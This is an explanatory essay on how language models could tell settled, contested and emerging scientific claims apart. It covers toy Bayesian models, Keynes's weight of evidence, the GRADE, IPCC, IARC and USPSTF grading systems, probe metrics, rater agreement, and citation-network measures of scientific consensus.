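# Teaching language models to distinguish settled, contested and emerging scientific claims

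## Truth, probability and the maturity of evidence

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people now ask these programs scientific questions, such as whether a drug works, whether a food raises the risk of cancer, or how fast an ice sheet is melting. An answer can be right or wrong about the claim itself and, separately, about how much evidence supports it. That evidence might be forty years of consistent research or one small experiment that nobody has repeated. The extent of this support is the maturity of the evidence, and the question is whether language models can represent and report it.

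Maturity depends on how much good evidence bears on a claim, how far the evidence and the experts agree, and how far new evidence would move the verdict. Claims then fall roughly into three kinds:

- A claim is *settled* when plentiful, consistent evidence backs or refutes it, so that one more study would hardly move the verdict.
- A claim is *contested* when much evidence exists but points in different directions, or when the experts who have read it disagree.
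- A claim is *emerging* when little evidence exists yet, so that the next study could move the verdict a long way.

A claim can be settled as false. Decades of strong research contradict the claim that vaccines cause autism, as *Vaccines don't cause autism. Here's how we know* (Center for Science in the Public Interest, 2026) explains. A claim can also have strong support and still be false. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) presents a large collection of medical claims for testing models, with separate labels for truth and strength of evidence. It includes 395 practices that were standard care until a randomised trial overturned them. Nearly all of these are labelled "false" and "strong evidence", with the second label describing the evidence as it appeared before the trial.

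The distinction is easy to lose when building a scale. Tayebi Arasteh's scale has four levels of support, and the lowest includes claims that a preventive service helps when an expert panel either recommends against it or finds too little evidence to judge. Grouping these claims is reasonable in a measure of support, since neither kind has much, but a measure of maturity should separate them because the panel had enough evidence to judge only the first kind.

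### A toy example

Suppose every study of a claim comes out either for or against it. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about an unknown proportion, here the share of all possible studies that would support the claim. Two numbers fix its shape, and we can set them to *a*, the number of studies for the claim, and *b*, the number against. The mean of the distribution is then *a*/(*a* + *b*), and one more supporting study raises it by *b*/((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)), which shrinks quickly as studies accumulate.

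| Kind of claim | Studies for, against | Mean | After one more study for | After one more study against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Contested | 50, 50 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Settled as true | 98, 2 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| Settled as false | 2, 98 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

The emerging and contested claims both have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for the emerging claim and 0.05 for the contested one. Classifying a claim requires both the mean and the standard deviation, because emerging and contested claims can have the same mean, and contested and settled claims both have narrow distributions.

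The toy model assumes that studies are independent and of equal quality, and real literatures violate both assumptions. Several papers may analyse the same patients. Laboratories copy each other's methods, including the flaws, and disappointing results often stay unpublished. One large randomised trial can outweigh many small studies. If the 98 supporting papers all drew on the same two datasets, the count of independent sources would be nearer (2, 2), and a claim that looked settled would be emerging.

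The model also treats the 50–50 split in the contested row as if each study were a fair coin toss, but a real split usually has a cause, such as different doses or different ways of measuring the outcome. A study that found the cause could move the verdict by much more than 0.005. The mean is the expected share of favourable studies, and it would equal the probability that the claim is true only under extra assumptions, which a bias common to every study would violate.

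### Probability and weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) gave the philosophical version of this distinction in "The Weight of Arguments", a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability*. For Keynes, probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always adds weight.

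Keynes illustrated this with two urns. The first holds equal numbers of black and white balls. In the second, nobody knows the proportions, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument for that figure has more weight in the first. Keynes also argued that a proposition and its denial always have equal weight, because any evidence for one is evidence against the other, so "settled as false" is a valid category.

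Keynes warned against equating the weight of evidence with its precision. More evidence usually narrows the range of likely answers, but not always. In the toy model, one study contradicting the (98, 2) claim adds evidence but slightly widens the distribution, raising its standard deviation from 0.014 to 0.017.

The weight of evidence helps explain what a balanced verdict means, but it does not capture disagreement by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that evidence can be balanced because there isn't enough of it, or because different pieces favour different hypotheses. The first case describes an emerging claim and the second a contested one.

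Keynes was unsure whether weight matters in practice, and admitted he had trouble thinking of a clear example in which it should change what a person does. One later candidate is Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. One explanation is that people avoid bets whose odds they don't know. Another is that they suspect whoever is offering the bet. Philosophers who accept the first explanation often give blue a range of probabilities, from zero to two thirds, and keep red at one third.

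As Peden (2018) points out, "weight of evidence" in law usually means the balance of evidence about guilt or innocence, which is close to what Keynes contrasted with weight. The term "maturity" avoids this confusion and also covers agreement, which Keynes's weight leaves out.

### How claims lose their qualifiers

Scientists usually signal the maturity of a claim through their wording, and rarely with numbers. In *An Anthropologist Visits the Laboratory*, a chapter of *Laboratory Life*, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar (1979) sorted statements from a hormone laboratory's papers and conversations into five types. Type 1 is speculation, common at the ends of papers and in private talk. Type 2 is a claim with a comment on how good the evidence is. Type 3 attributes the claim to somebody, often with a reference. Type 4 is a bare assertion, as in a textbook, and type 5 is a fact so familiar that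 nobody writes it down.

Latour and Woolgar argue that as a claim becomes a fact, it loses the phrases that qualify it, which they call modalities. For example, "the structure was reported to be X" becomes "the structure is X". They traced one paper from the laboratory they studied through 53 later papers, which cited it 62 times. Of those citations, 31 used its conclusion as a fact, and only one of the citing papers raised doubts.

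The wording is an imperfect guide, as Latour and Woolgar knew. A reference can make a claim look less certain, because it reminds the reader that a particular person made it, or more certain, because it shows that the claim has support. The effect depends on context. *Latour's Prosaic Science*, a critique of the book, places Latour among the anti-realists, who think that people construct facts rather than discover them. The observation about grammar holds whether or not they are right, but judging whether a claim *deserved* to lose its qualifiers requires examining the evidence.

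### Is science ever settled?

In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) argues that some claims will not be overturned for as long as science continues, and that outsiders can identify them without studying the evidence themselves. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers gives two criteria for such claims. The first is that at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state the claim without hedging and, if asked, would call it an established scientific fact. The second is that their community is large, international and diverse in its perspectives. According to Vickers, no claim that met both criteria has ever been overturned.

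The first criterion uses a survey to check whether a claim has lost its modalities, meaning that scientists now state it without qualification. The survey question must be worded precisely because, as Vickers told The Philosopher, scientists can agree that a theory is the front runner without agreeing that it is true.

The obvious counterexample is nineteenth-century physics, whose practitioners were very sure of themselves shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics arrived. Vickers replies in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* (2023) that those physicists fail the diversity test because they were a small group of wealthy men from a few Western countries. Vickers admits to being free to set that standard high. The perfect record is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because it partly results from the choice of standard and nobody surveyed the scientists of 1890. Cases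 where instruments later checked a consensus directly are better evidence. For example, geologists agreed that continents drift before satellites could measure the movement, and satellite measurements then confirmed it.

Vickers's criteria are sufficient but not necessary, so a claim that falls short of 95% agreement may still be settled. They apply to single claims, not to whole topics. "Smoking causes cancer" is established, while much about how it does so remains open, so it makes no sense to ask whether cancer research is settled. The criteria are hard to apply in practice because data on what scientists think are scarce. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, therefore set out to build an international network for surveying scientists.

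One objection to all this is that science is never settled. The serious version comes from history. Naomi Oreskes, a historian whom Vickers quotes, holds that scientific truths are perishable, though she also thinks that people should trust science. The political version is cruder, and the mathematical biologist Kit Yates gives examples of it in Live Science's *There is such a thing as 'settled science'*. The US politician Nancy Mace used the phrase when asked about the causes of climate change, and Senator Roger Marshall used it to argue for more research into vaccines and autism.

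Yates replies that being less than 100% certain is very different from being at 50–50. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but Newton's still gives the right answers, to a known precision, in the conditions where physicists had tested it. In the toy example, it would take 96 contrary studies in a row to lower the (98, 2) claim to 0.5, and one study, or one dissenting senator, would barely move it. Nearly every scientific claim could change, so the useful question is how much evidence it would take.

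Institutions can also change their wording when the evidence has not changed. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported. A language model that relied on that page would have treated a refuted claim as an open question again only because the wording changed.

### What a language model learns, and how researchers measure it

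A language model is a network that can have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, the network receives passages from a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later stages train the model on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text.

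The first stage doesn't reward truth or good evidence as such. Anything a model learns about maturity comes from how people write. It can learn from hedges and citations, though these are ambiguous in the way Latour and Woolgar described. Frequency can mislead it badly, because the press may repeat one striking result thousands of times, while a field's papers hardly ever state its most secure facts, the type 5 statements.

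Researchers can look for maturity in what a model writes or in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. To read the activations, they use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. Tayebi Arasteh, for example, ran graded medical claims through each model, recorded the activations at the last token of every claim, trained a probe on 14,425 claims and tested it on 3,093 others. A successful probe shows that the information is there in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned only which words tend to go with which grade.

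Probes are often scored by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. In 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The median AUROC, averaged over the four grades, was 71.8%.

Stated probabilities need other measures. *Calibration* is how closely the probabilities match the outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it rates at 0.7 should turn out true. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. A rating of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

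A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If 70% of the claims in a set are true, a model that answers 0.7 every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives true and false claims the same probability. A model that gives every true claim 0.60 and every false one 0.55 has a perfect AUROC of 1 but is poorly calibrated.

All three measures can also miss the maturity of the evidence entirely. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 for both the emerging claim and the contested one. Both answers may be the best available, and no method of scoring probabilities against outcomes will penalise the model for treating the two claims alike. To find out whether the model distinguishes the claims, a researcher has to ask for more than a probability, such as a grade for the evidence, or show it one new study and measure how much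 its answer changes.

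## How expert bodies grade evidence

Asking a model to grade evidence requires a scale and a set of correct answers. Researchers often borrow both from expert bodies, which have already graded thousands of claims. For example, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, used the official labels, or *evidence grades*, for 8,094 climate statements and 1,053 possible causes of cancer. Grades from different bodies look alike but apply to different things.

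### GRADE: certainty about one effect

Since 2000, a group of researchers and doctors has developed GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method for rating health evidence. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, has adopted it. A systematic review follows a fixed procedure to gather and appraise all the research on one question. The reviewers then use GRADE to rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low.

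They begin with the design of the studies. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who didn't, start at low. The reviewers then lower the rating, by one level or more, for any of five reasons:

- *Risk of bias*: the studies had flaws, such as many participants dropping out.
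- *Inconsistency*: the studies' results differ widely and nobody can explain why.
- *Indirectness*: the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- *Imprecision*: the data are so few that the plausible results include both a useful effect and none.
- *Publication bias*: studies with disappointing results probably stayed unpublished.

Less often, reviewers raise a rating, which they can do when the effect is very large, when bigger doses have bigger effects, or when the remaining differences between the groups would tend to hide the effect. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, a very large effect makes people more certain that there is at least a small effect.

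Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, give the example of compression stockings on flights of more than six hours. One outcome was swelling, scored from 0 to 10. Average scores without stockings ranged from 6 to 9, and stockings lowered them by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 4.9). The data came from six studies with 1,246 people.

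The rating started at high. The reviewers lowered it to moderate for indirectness because nobody had validated the swelling scale. They lowered it again, to low, for risk of bias because the measurement was unblinded, meaning that whoever scored the swelling could have known who had worn stockings.

The evidence in this example is weak, even though the effect is large and the confidence interval is narrow. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty from having a limited number of participants, and it would be just as narrow if every measurement were biased in the same direction.

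The same review grades other outcomes differently, so the claim "compression stockings work on long flights" has no single grade. The table also includes two results from a second example in the same chapter, about giving children probiotics alongside antibiotics.

| Treatment and outcome | Result | Reasons for lowering | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings: deep vein clots without symptoms | 1 per 1,000 instead of 10, in low-risk travellers | None | High |
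| Stockings: clots in surface veins | 6 per 1,000 instead of 13 | Imprecision | Moderate |
| Stockings: swelling | 4.7 points lower | Indirectness, risk of bias | Low |
| Probiotics: diarrhoea in children over 5 | 9% instead of 11.2% | Risk of bias, imprecision | Low |
| Probiotics: duration of diarrhoea | 0.6 fewer days | Imprecision, inconsistency | Low |

The last three rows share a grade but describe different situations. The result on diarrhoea in children over five came from only 624 children, so one large trial could change the conclusion, as with an emerging claim. The five studies of duration disagreed by much more than chance would explain, which is closer to a contested claim. A dataset that records only the grade, and not the reasons for lowering it, therefore loses information about how mature a claim is.

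GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of any recommendation. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) calls this GRADE's defining feature. It gives the example of high-quality evidence that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months in one kind of advanced lung cancer. A panel could still recommend the combination only weakly, because some patients would not accept the side effects for so small a gain.

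### The IPCC: evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the procedure its authors follow. For each finding, a team first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It then separately rates the degree of agreement as low, medium or high.

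The team's judgements of evidence and agreement form a grid of nine cells, which it uses to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but no formula determines the level, and two teams can give different levels to findings in the same cell. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two terms without a confidence level.

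The separate scale for agreement, which the other three systems lack, distinguishes contested claims from emerging ones. A finding with robust evidence but low agreement is contested, while one with limited evidence is emerging, even if the few people who have studied it agree. The distinction is imperfect because the evidence rating also depends on how consistent the evidence is, so conflicting studies could lower either rating or both.

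The final confidence level combines the two judgements, so "medium confidence" might come from limited evidence with high agreement or from robust evidence with low agreement. Under the guidance, authors should explain their judgements in the chapter text, and readers have to look there to find out which case applies.

The IPCC rates confidence separately from probability, which has its own scale. On that scale, "likely" means at least 66% and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use that last phrase to express a lack of knowledge. In Keynes's example of two urns, the phrase fits the chance of drawing a white ball from the urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls, but not from the urn whose contents are unknown.

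Authors may also state a finding as fact, without a label, when the evidence for it is overwhelming. Latour and Woolgar observed that facts lose their qualifiers, and the guidance makes this an official rule. It also reserves low and very low confidence for areas of major concern, so many weak findings are left out. A dataset of labelled IPCC sentences will therefore contain too few of both the most settled and the least supported claims.

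Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes complaints that Fifth Assessment Report authors applied the IPCC's uncertainty framework inconsistently, and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. According to *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, confidence statements often rest on expert judgement where a transparent, repeatable process would be better. It proposes basing them on systematic reviews, which would bring the IPCC closer to GRADE.

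### IARC: whether something can cause cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts "agents" (chemicals, occupations and other exposures) into groups by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. In the preamble to its reports, IARC (2019) distinguishes a *hazard*, an agent capable of causing cancer, from a *risk*, the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure. The groups cover only the hazard, so tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, though smoking causes far more cancer.

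A working group of experts first assesses three kinds of evidence separately: studies of cancer in humans, studies of cancer in animals, and *mechanistic* evidence about how the agent acts on cells. It then combines them into one of four groups:

- Group 1: the agent causes cancer in humans.
- Group 2A: it probably does.
- Group 2B: it possibly does.
- Group 3: the evidence does not allow a classification.

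Sufficient evidence in humans is enough for Group 1. Group 2B requires just one of limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals or strong mechanistic evidence, according to the 2025 chart that the Belgian research group BBEMG reproduces in *Hazard classification of IARC*.

Two agents that IARC (2024) assessed at the same meeting show how it combines different kinds of evidence. It put talc in Group 2A based on limited evidence that talc causes ovarian cancer in humans, sufficient evidence from animals and strong mechanistic evidence. It put acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, in Group 1 because there was sufficient evidence that it causes lung cancer in humans. The evidence that acrylonitrile causes bladder cancer was only limited, so citing the Group 1 label to claim that it does would overstate the working group's finding.

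The scale also has no category for a claim that is settled as false. The 2025 chart ends at Group 3, which means only that the experts could not classify the agent. Lacombe and colleagues also list an older Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic". Without that group, an agent for which thorough studies found no harm gets the same label as an agent that has not been studied.

### The Task Force: certainty combined with benefit

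The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel of experts that makes recommendations about services such as cancer screening for people without symptoms. It assigns letter grades based on the size of the *net benefit* (the benefits minus the harms) and on certainty, which it defines as the likelihood that its assessment of the net benefit is correct. The grid in its procedure manual combines the two as follows:

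| Certainty | Substantial benefit | Moderate benefit | Small benefit | No benefit, or net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

The Task Force gives a service an A when it is highly certain that the service is beneficial. It gives a D when it is at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good, so a D can reflect as much certainty as an A. If many good trials show that a screening test saves no lives, the test gets a D, and the claim that it helps is settled as false. Someone who read the grades from A to D as a scale of evidence strength would wrongly conclude that the evidence on that claim is weak.

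The I stands for "insufficient". The manual's definition covers evidence that is lacking, of poor quality or conflicting, so a question that nobody has studied and a question on which good studies disagree can receive the same letter. The grade therefore does not distinguish emerging claims from contested ones, as the first section defines those terms.

B has a similar problem, since it covers three cells of the grid and two levels of certainty. The same service can also have different grades for different patients. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* lists screening for colorectal cancer as an A for people aged 50 to 75, a B from 45 to 49 and a C above 75. No single grade is therefore correct for a claim about this screening that omits the age group.

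### Levels defined by what would overturn a claim

Maturity also depends on how far new evidence would move the verdict. The Task Force considers this when it judges certainty. In the USPSTF's *Grade Definitions*, high certainty means that later research would probably not change the conclusion much, and moderate certainty means that it could. The published letter then merges that judgement with the size of the benefit. A newer scheme applies the idea to single findings and builds every level on it. Bouzinier and Etin (2026), in *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence*, propose a format for recording what genetics papers found, along with a credibility rating for each finding. They define the levels of credibility by what would make a curator, the person who maintains the record, stop accepting the finding:

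- *Very high*: the curator accepts the finding even if other evidence directly contradicts it, and reconsiders only if the opposing case is stronger.
- *High*: the curator accepts it until evidence of similar strength contradicts it.
- *Medium*: the curator accepts it only with support from an independent source or a different type of evidence.
- *Low*: the curator records it but does not rely on it until someone replicates it.

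This resembles the toy example in the first section, where one contrary study lowered confidence in an emerging claim much more than in a settled one. Researchers can also use it to judge how a language model reacts to a new study. If the study contradicts a claim, the model should give up the claim only when the claim's stated level implies that it should.

The scheme rates credibility separately from the direction of the result, so a rigorous study that finds no effect can be rated highly credible. It also gives separate ratings for factors such as sample size and replication, because different users may weigh them differently.

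The evidence for the scheme is thin so far. Bouzinier and Etin tried it on six papers, which yielded 28 items of evidence. One researcher annotated four of the papers. An AI assistant drafted the annotations for the other two, and a human reviewed them. Of the nine items the assistant drafted, the reviewer approved one unchanged, approved three with minor flags and edited five. The edits mostly changed the categories and credibility ratings, and the factual content needed less correction. Nine items are too few to generalise from, but they fit the idea that a model can report what a study found and still misjudge how much to rely on it.

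### How far raters agree

All of these systems depend on human judgement. In the stockings example, a stricter reviewer might lower the rating by two levels for the lack of blinding and reach "very low". A more lenient reviewer might count the unvalidated scale and the lack of blinding as one measurement problem and stop at "moderate". Both could defend their ratings under GRADE.

The *GRADE Handbook* by Schünemann and colleagues acknowledges that raters will sometimes have legitimate disagreements, but states that people with suitable training produce reliable ratings. It cites a 2013 study by Mustafa and colleagues as support but doesn't give a figure for reliability. Anyone who wants to use the grades as an answer key needs that figure, because disagreement between raters limits how well any model can score.

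The limit differs from the rate of agreement, as an invented example shows. Suppose each body of evidence has one best GRADE level. Every panel independently chooses that level 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two panels then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%. Studies of raters often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for chance and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If the four levels are equally common, chance agreement is 25%, and kappa is (0.653 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.54.

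A model that always gave the best level would match one panel's labels 80% of the time, compared with 65% for a second panel. A model could score higher only by predicting that panel's mistakes, for example because it had read the panel's report. A score near 100% might therefore mean that the model is recalling labels it has seen. The example also leaves out any error that all panels share, which would make the labels worse without reducing agreement.

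The other bodies reveal even less about disagreement. IARC's working groups meet for about eight days and aim for consensus. The Task Force adopts a grade when two thirds of its members vote for it, and it publishes no minority reports. Its minutes record the result of a vote but not the count, so readers cannot tell a unanimous D from one that narrowly passed.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that members write down their own assessments before the discussion starts. If those first assessments were published, people training models could use the spread of opinion as evidence about whether a claim is contested.

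### Why the scales cannot simply be merged

To get more training data, a researcher may be tempted to convert all these labels to one scale from weak to strong. The table shows where each kind of claim would come from.

| System | What the experts grade | Settled as false | Contested | Emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Certainty about the size of one effect | High certainty of little or no effect | Lower grade, with inconsistency as a reason | Lower grade, often with imprecision as a reason |
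| IPCC | Confidence in a finding | High confidence in the opposite finding | Low agreement despite much evidence | Limited evidence |
| IARC | Evidence that an agent can cause cancer | No group of its own | No group of its own | No group of its own |
| USPSTF | Certainty about net benefit, and its size | D | I | I |

If the conversion groups the lowest categories of each system, it puts D, I and Group 3 together. The scale in Tayebi Arasteh's collection of medical claims, described in the first section, combines D and I in this way. A model trained on such a scale would learn to describe a service that many trials have shown to be useless the same way as one that nobody has tested.

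Matching the middle categories is no easier, because the systems weigh evidence differently. Strong results in animals and cells helped place talc in Group 2A, although the human evidence was limited. A reviewer using GRADE to rate talc's effect on the risk of ovarian cancer would treat the animal studies as indirect evidence. The two grades could therefore differ even if the experts agreed about every study.

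Bouzinier and Etin searched the Unified Medical Language System, which links the terms of many medical vocabularies, for an existing term for each of their four levels. Their 174 queries returned 497 concepts, none of which met the criteria they had set in advance. "Very high", for instance, described the amount of something measured, and one set of terms called "level of evidence" ranked study designs. In their comparison with GRADE, "very high" has no counterpart, because GRADE stops at "high" and rates a whole body of evidence, while their levels apply to single findings.

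A safer dataset would keep each original label with the name of its grading system and the exact question the experts answered. Where the source allows, it would also record separately whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim, how much evidence there is, and whether the studies and the experts agree. The reasons given with GRADE ratings and the IPCC's paired terms supply part of this information. A single letter from the Task Force usually doesn't, so for those claims someone has to read the recommendation statement to learn why the panel chose that letter.

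## Reading agreement and dispute from the scientific literature

Expert bodies grade only the claims they choose to review, so most scientific claims have no grade to look up. Papers are easier to get, and several teams have tried to use the citations, agreements and disagreements among them to estimate how far a field agrees on a claim, mostly without asking experts.

### Camps in a citation network

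In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, the sociologists Shwed and Bearman (2010) started from Latour's idea of a fact as a black box, which scientists use without looking inside. They reasoned that while a claim is in dispute, scientists mostly cite papers on their own side, so the citation network splits into camps, and that this split fades as a consensus forms. As The Conversation notes, the method rests on the assumption that scientists mostly cite papers they agree with.

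*Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) describes and reuses the procedure, which begins with a keyword search. For example, the search for ultraviolet light and cancer paired words such as "tanning" and "solar" with words such as "melanoma". The researchers then sort the papers into overlapping windows of years, link the papers that cite each other within each window, and use software to find groups with many links inside them and few between them.

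The measure of the split is *modularity*. It compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share that would fall there by chance if every paper kept its number of links. Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, give a general formula, which for a simple network comes to:

*Q* = Σ [ *L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)² ]

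The sum runs over the groups. Here *m* is the number of links in the whole network, *L* is the number inside the group, and *d* is the sum of the link counts of the papers in the group, so each internal link counts twice.

For example, six papers might form two camps of three, with each paper linked to both others in its camp. If one link joins the camps, there are 7 links in total (*m*), each camp has 3 internal links (*L*), and the link counts of the papers in each camp add up to 7 (*d*). The modularity score is then *Q* = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.357. If four links join the camps, *m* and *d* both rise to 10, and *Q* falls to 2 × (3/10 − 1/4) = 0.10. A score of 0 means that the groups have no more internal links than chance would give them.

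Modularity also depends on the size of the network, so researchers scale it by the logarithm of the number of papers before they compare years. They treat a score that falls and stays low as the sign of consensus.

Shwed and Bearman tried this on six claims that scientists now treat as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't. They added two that they regarded as contested at the time, on mobile phones and cancer and on vaccines and autism. They later described three patterns:

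- In a *spiral*, scientists settle the main question quickly and move on to new ones. Climate research did this in the early 1990s, when it turned from whether humans were warming the planet to matters such as the behaviour of clouds.
- In a *cyclical* pattern, the field keeps returning to the same question, as research on smoking did.
- In a *flat* pattern, research goes on answering outside criticism that has no bearing on the science. Their example is vaccines and autism.

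The researchers were surprised that their measure showed high contestation over smoking in the 1970s. According to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, they traced this through interviews to scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette. An article in The Conversation attributes it to the tobacco industry, which paid for publishable but biased studies. Both explanations could be right. But scientists could look for a safer cigarette without doubting that ordinary ones cause cancer, so part of the apparent dispute may have been a new line of work with its own literature.

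The researchers also compared the scores with the dates of official statements. The US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came out before the network had settled, and the IPCC's 2007 report came out well after. The measure therefore doesn't simply reproduce official judgments, though the dates alone don't show which was the better guide.

When Adams and Light applied the method to 19,430 papers from a search on same-sex parenting, modularity fell sharply from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s and then stayed low. The search had also picked up irrelevant work, such as studies of same-sex twins, so they repeated the analysis on three smaller networks built outwards from sources cited in legal briefs and a paediatric statement. The same pattern appeared, but consensus seemed to arrive later the narrower the sample was, so a date read from such a curve is only approximate.

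Modularity alone can't separate a claim that is settled as true from one that is settled as false, so adams and Light had to read the field's most cited papers to learn what it had agreed on. Those papers found no difference between these children and others. Modularity is also a poor guide to emerging claims, because a handful of papers can swing the score widely. adams and Light left out the earliest years for this reason.

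### Citing a paper in order to attack it

The method treats every citation as a positive link. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting communities through network data*, objected that scientists also cite work they think is wrong. They extended modularity to include negative links and found that the small share of negative links common in science was enough to change the groups substantially. They also argued that groups found without negative links are specialised subfields, and that not citing a paper doesn't express disagreement with it.

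In the six-paper example, suppose that three of the four links between the camps come from papers attacking the other side. Modularity would fall from 0.357 to 0.10 as the dispute intensified, and the method would report a growing consensus. Leaving out those three links would bring the score back to 0.357. Something similar happened in the parenting literature. adams and Light point out that defenders of the consensus had to cite a dissenting 2012 paper by Mark Regnerus to rebut it, which made that paper look more important.

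Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of the groups. They added that telling supportive citations from critical ones takes expert judgement, which their method was designed to avoid. This helps in a heated dispute, where the choice of experts can decide the answer, but only if the score tracks agreement. Other studies give reasons to doubt that it always does.

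*Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* followed research in two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008. Modularity rose over the period, meaning that research communities grew further apart, as specialisation would produce. But it dropped sharply when the journals began to label articles by discipline, which would be unlikely if a dispute over the facts had divided the communities.

A fall in modularity can be just as ambiguous. Nakajima and colleagues measured modularity in a slightly different network, made up of the outside papers that a field's authors cite together. It fell in all three areas they studied, at about the time each took shape or changed direction. In superstring theory, the fall coincided with the "first superstring revolution" of the mid-1980s. Physicists had come to draw on a common body of work, which does not mean they agreed that the theory was true.

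The most awkward case is high-temperature superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance at temperatures too high for the conventional theory to explain. *Community Structure of the Physical Review Citation Network* (2009) divided a family of physics journals into communities and found the one for this field among the most cohesive. Its internal modularity was 0.194, near the low end of the 0.16 to 0.50 range for larger communities. Yet Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* that physicists still have no broad consensus on how these materials work. The comparison isn't quite fair to Shwed and Bearman, who scale their scores and follow them over time. Still, rivals who read and cite the same papers can produce a cohesive citation network while disagreeing about the central question.

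### Looking for the words of disagreement

Another option is to read the sentence that contains the citation. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021) does this for 118 million citing sentences from nearly 3.9 million papers, published in Elsevier journals from 2000 to 2015. It counts a sentence as disagreement if the sentence contradicts another paper or reports a controversy in the field without taking sides.

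The researchers began with 13 families of words, such as "controversy", "refute" and "no consensus". To reduce false matches, they also searched for each family near words for studies, ideas, methods or results, which made 65 searches in total. For almost every search, two of them independently judged 50 random sentences without knowing which paper or field each came from.

In the full collection, about 3% of citing sentences contained a term from one of the 13 families, and "differ" and "contrast" accounted for 71% of those hits. The checking was necessary because both words often describe a measurement rather than a dispute. Disagreement expressed in these terms must therefore be rarer than 3%, although scientists can also disagree in words that the list doesn't include.

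By this measure, disagreement is most common in the social sciences and humanities and least common in mathematics and computer science, with large differences between the 817 smaller fields. The ranking does not measure how mature a field is. Lamers and colleagues point to local customs, and a field in which people rarely criticise each other in print may have just as many open questions.

They also separate disagreement from hedging. A scientist who writes that a drug "may" help is expressing uncertainty without contradicting anyone. This is close to the difference between emerging and contested claims, so counting both kinds of wording might make it possible to tell the two apart. Many hedges with few disputes would suggest an emerging claim.

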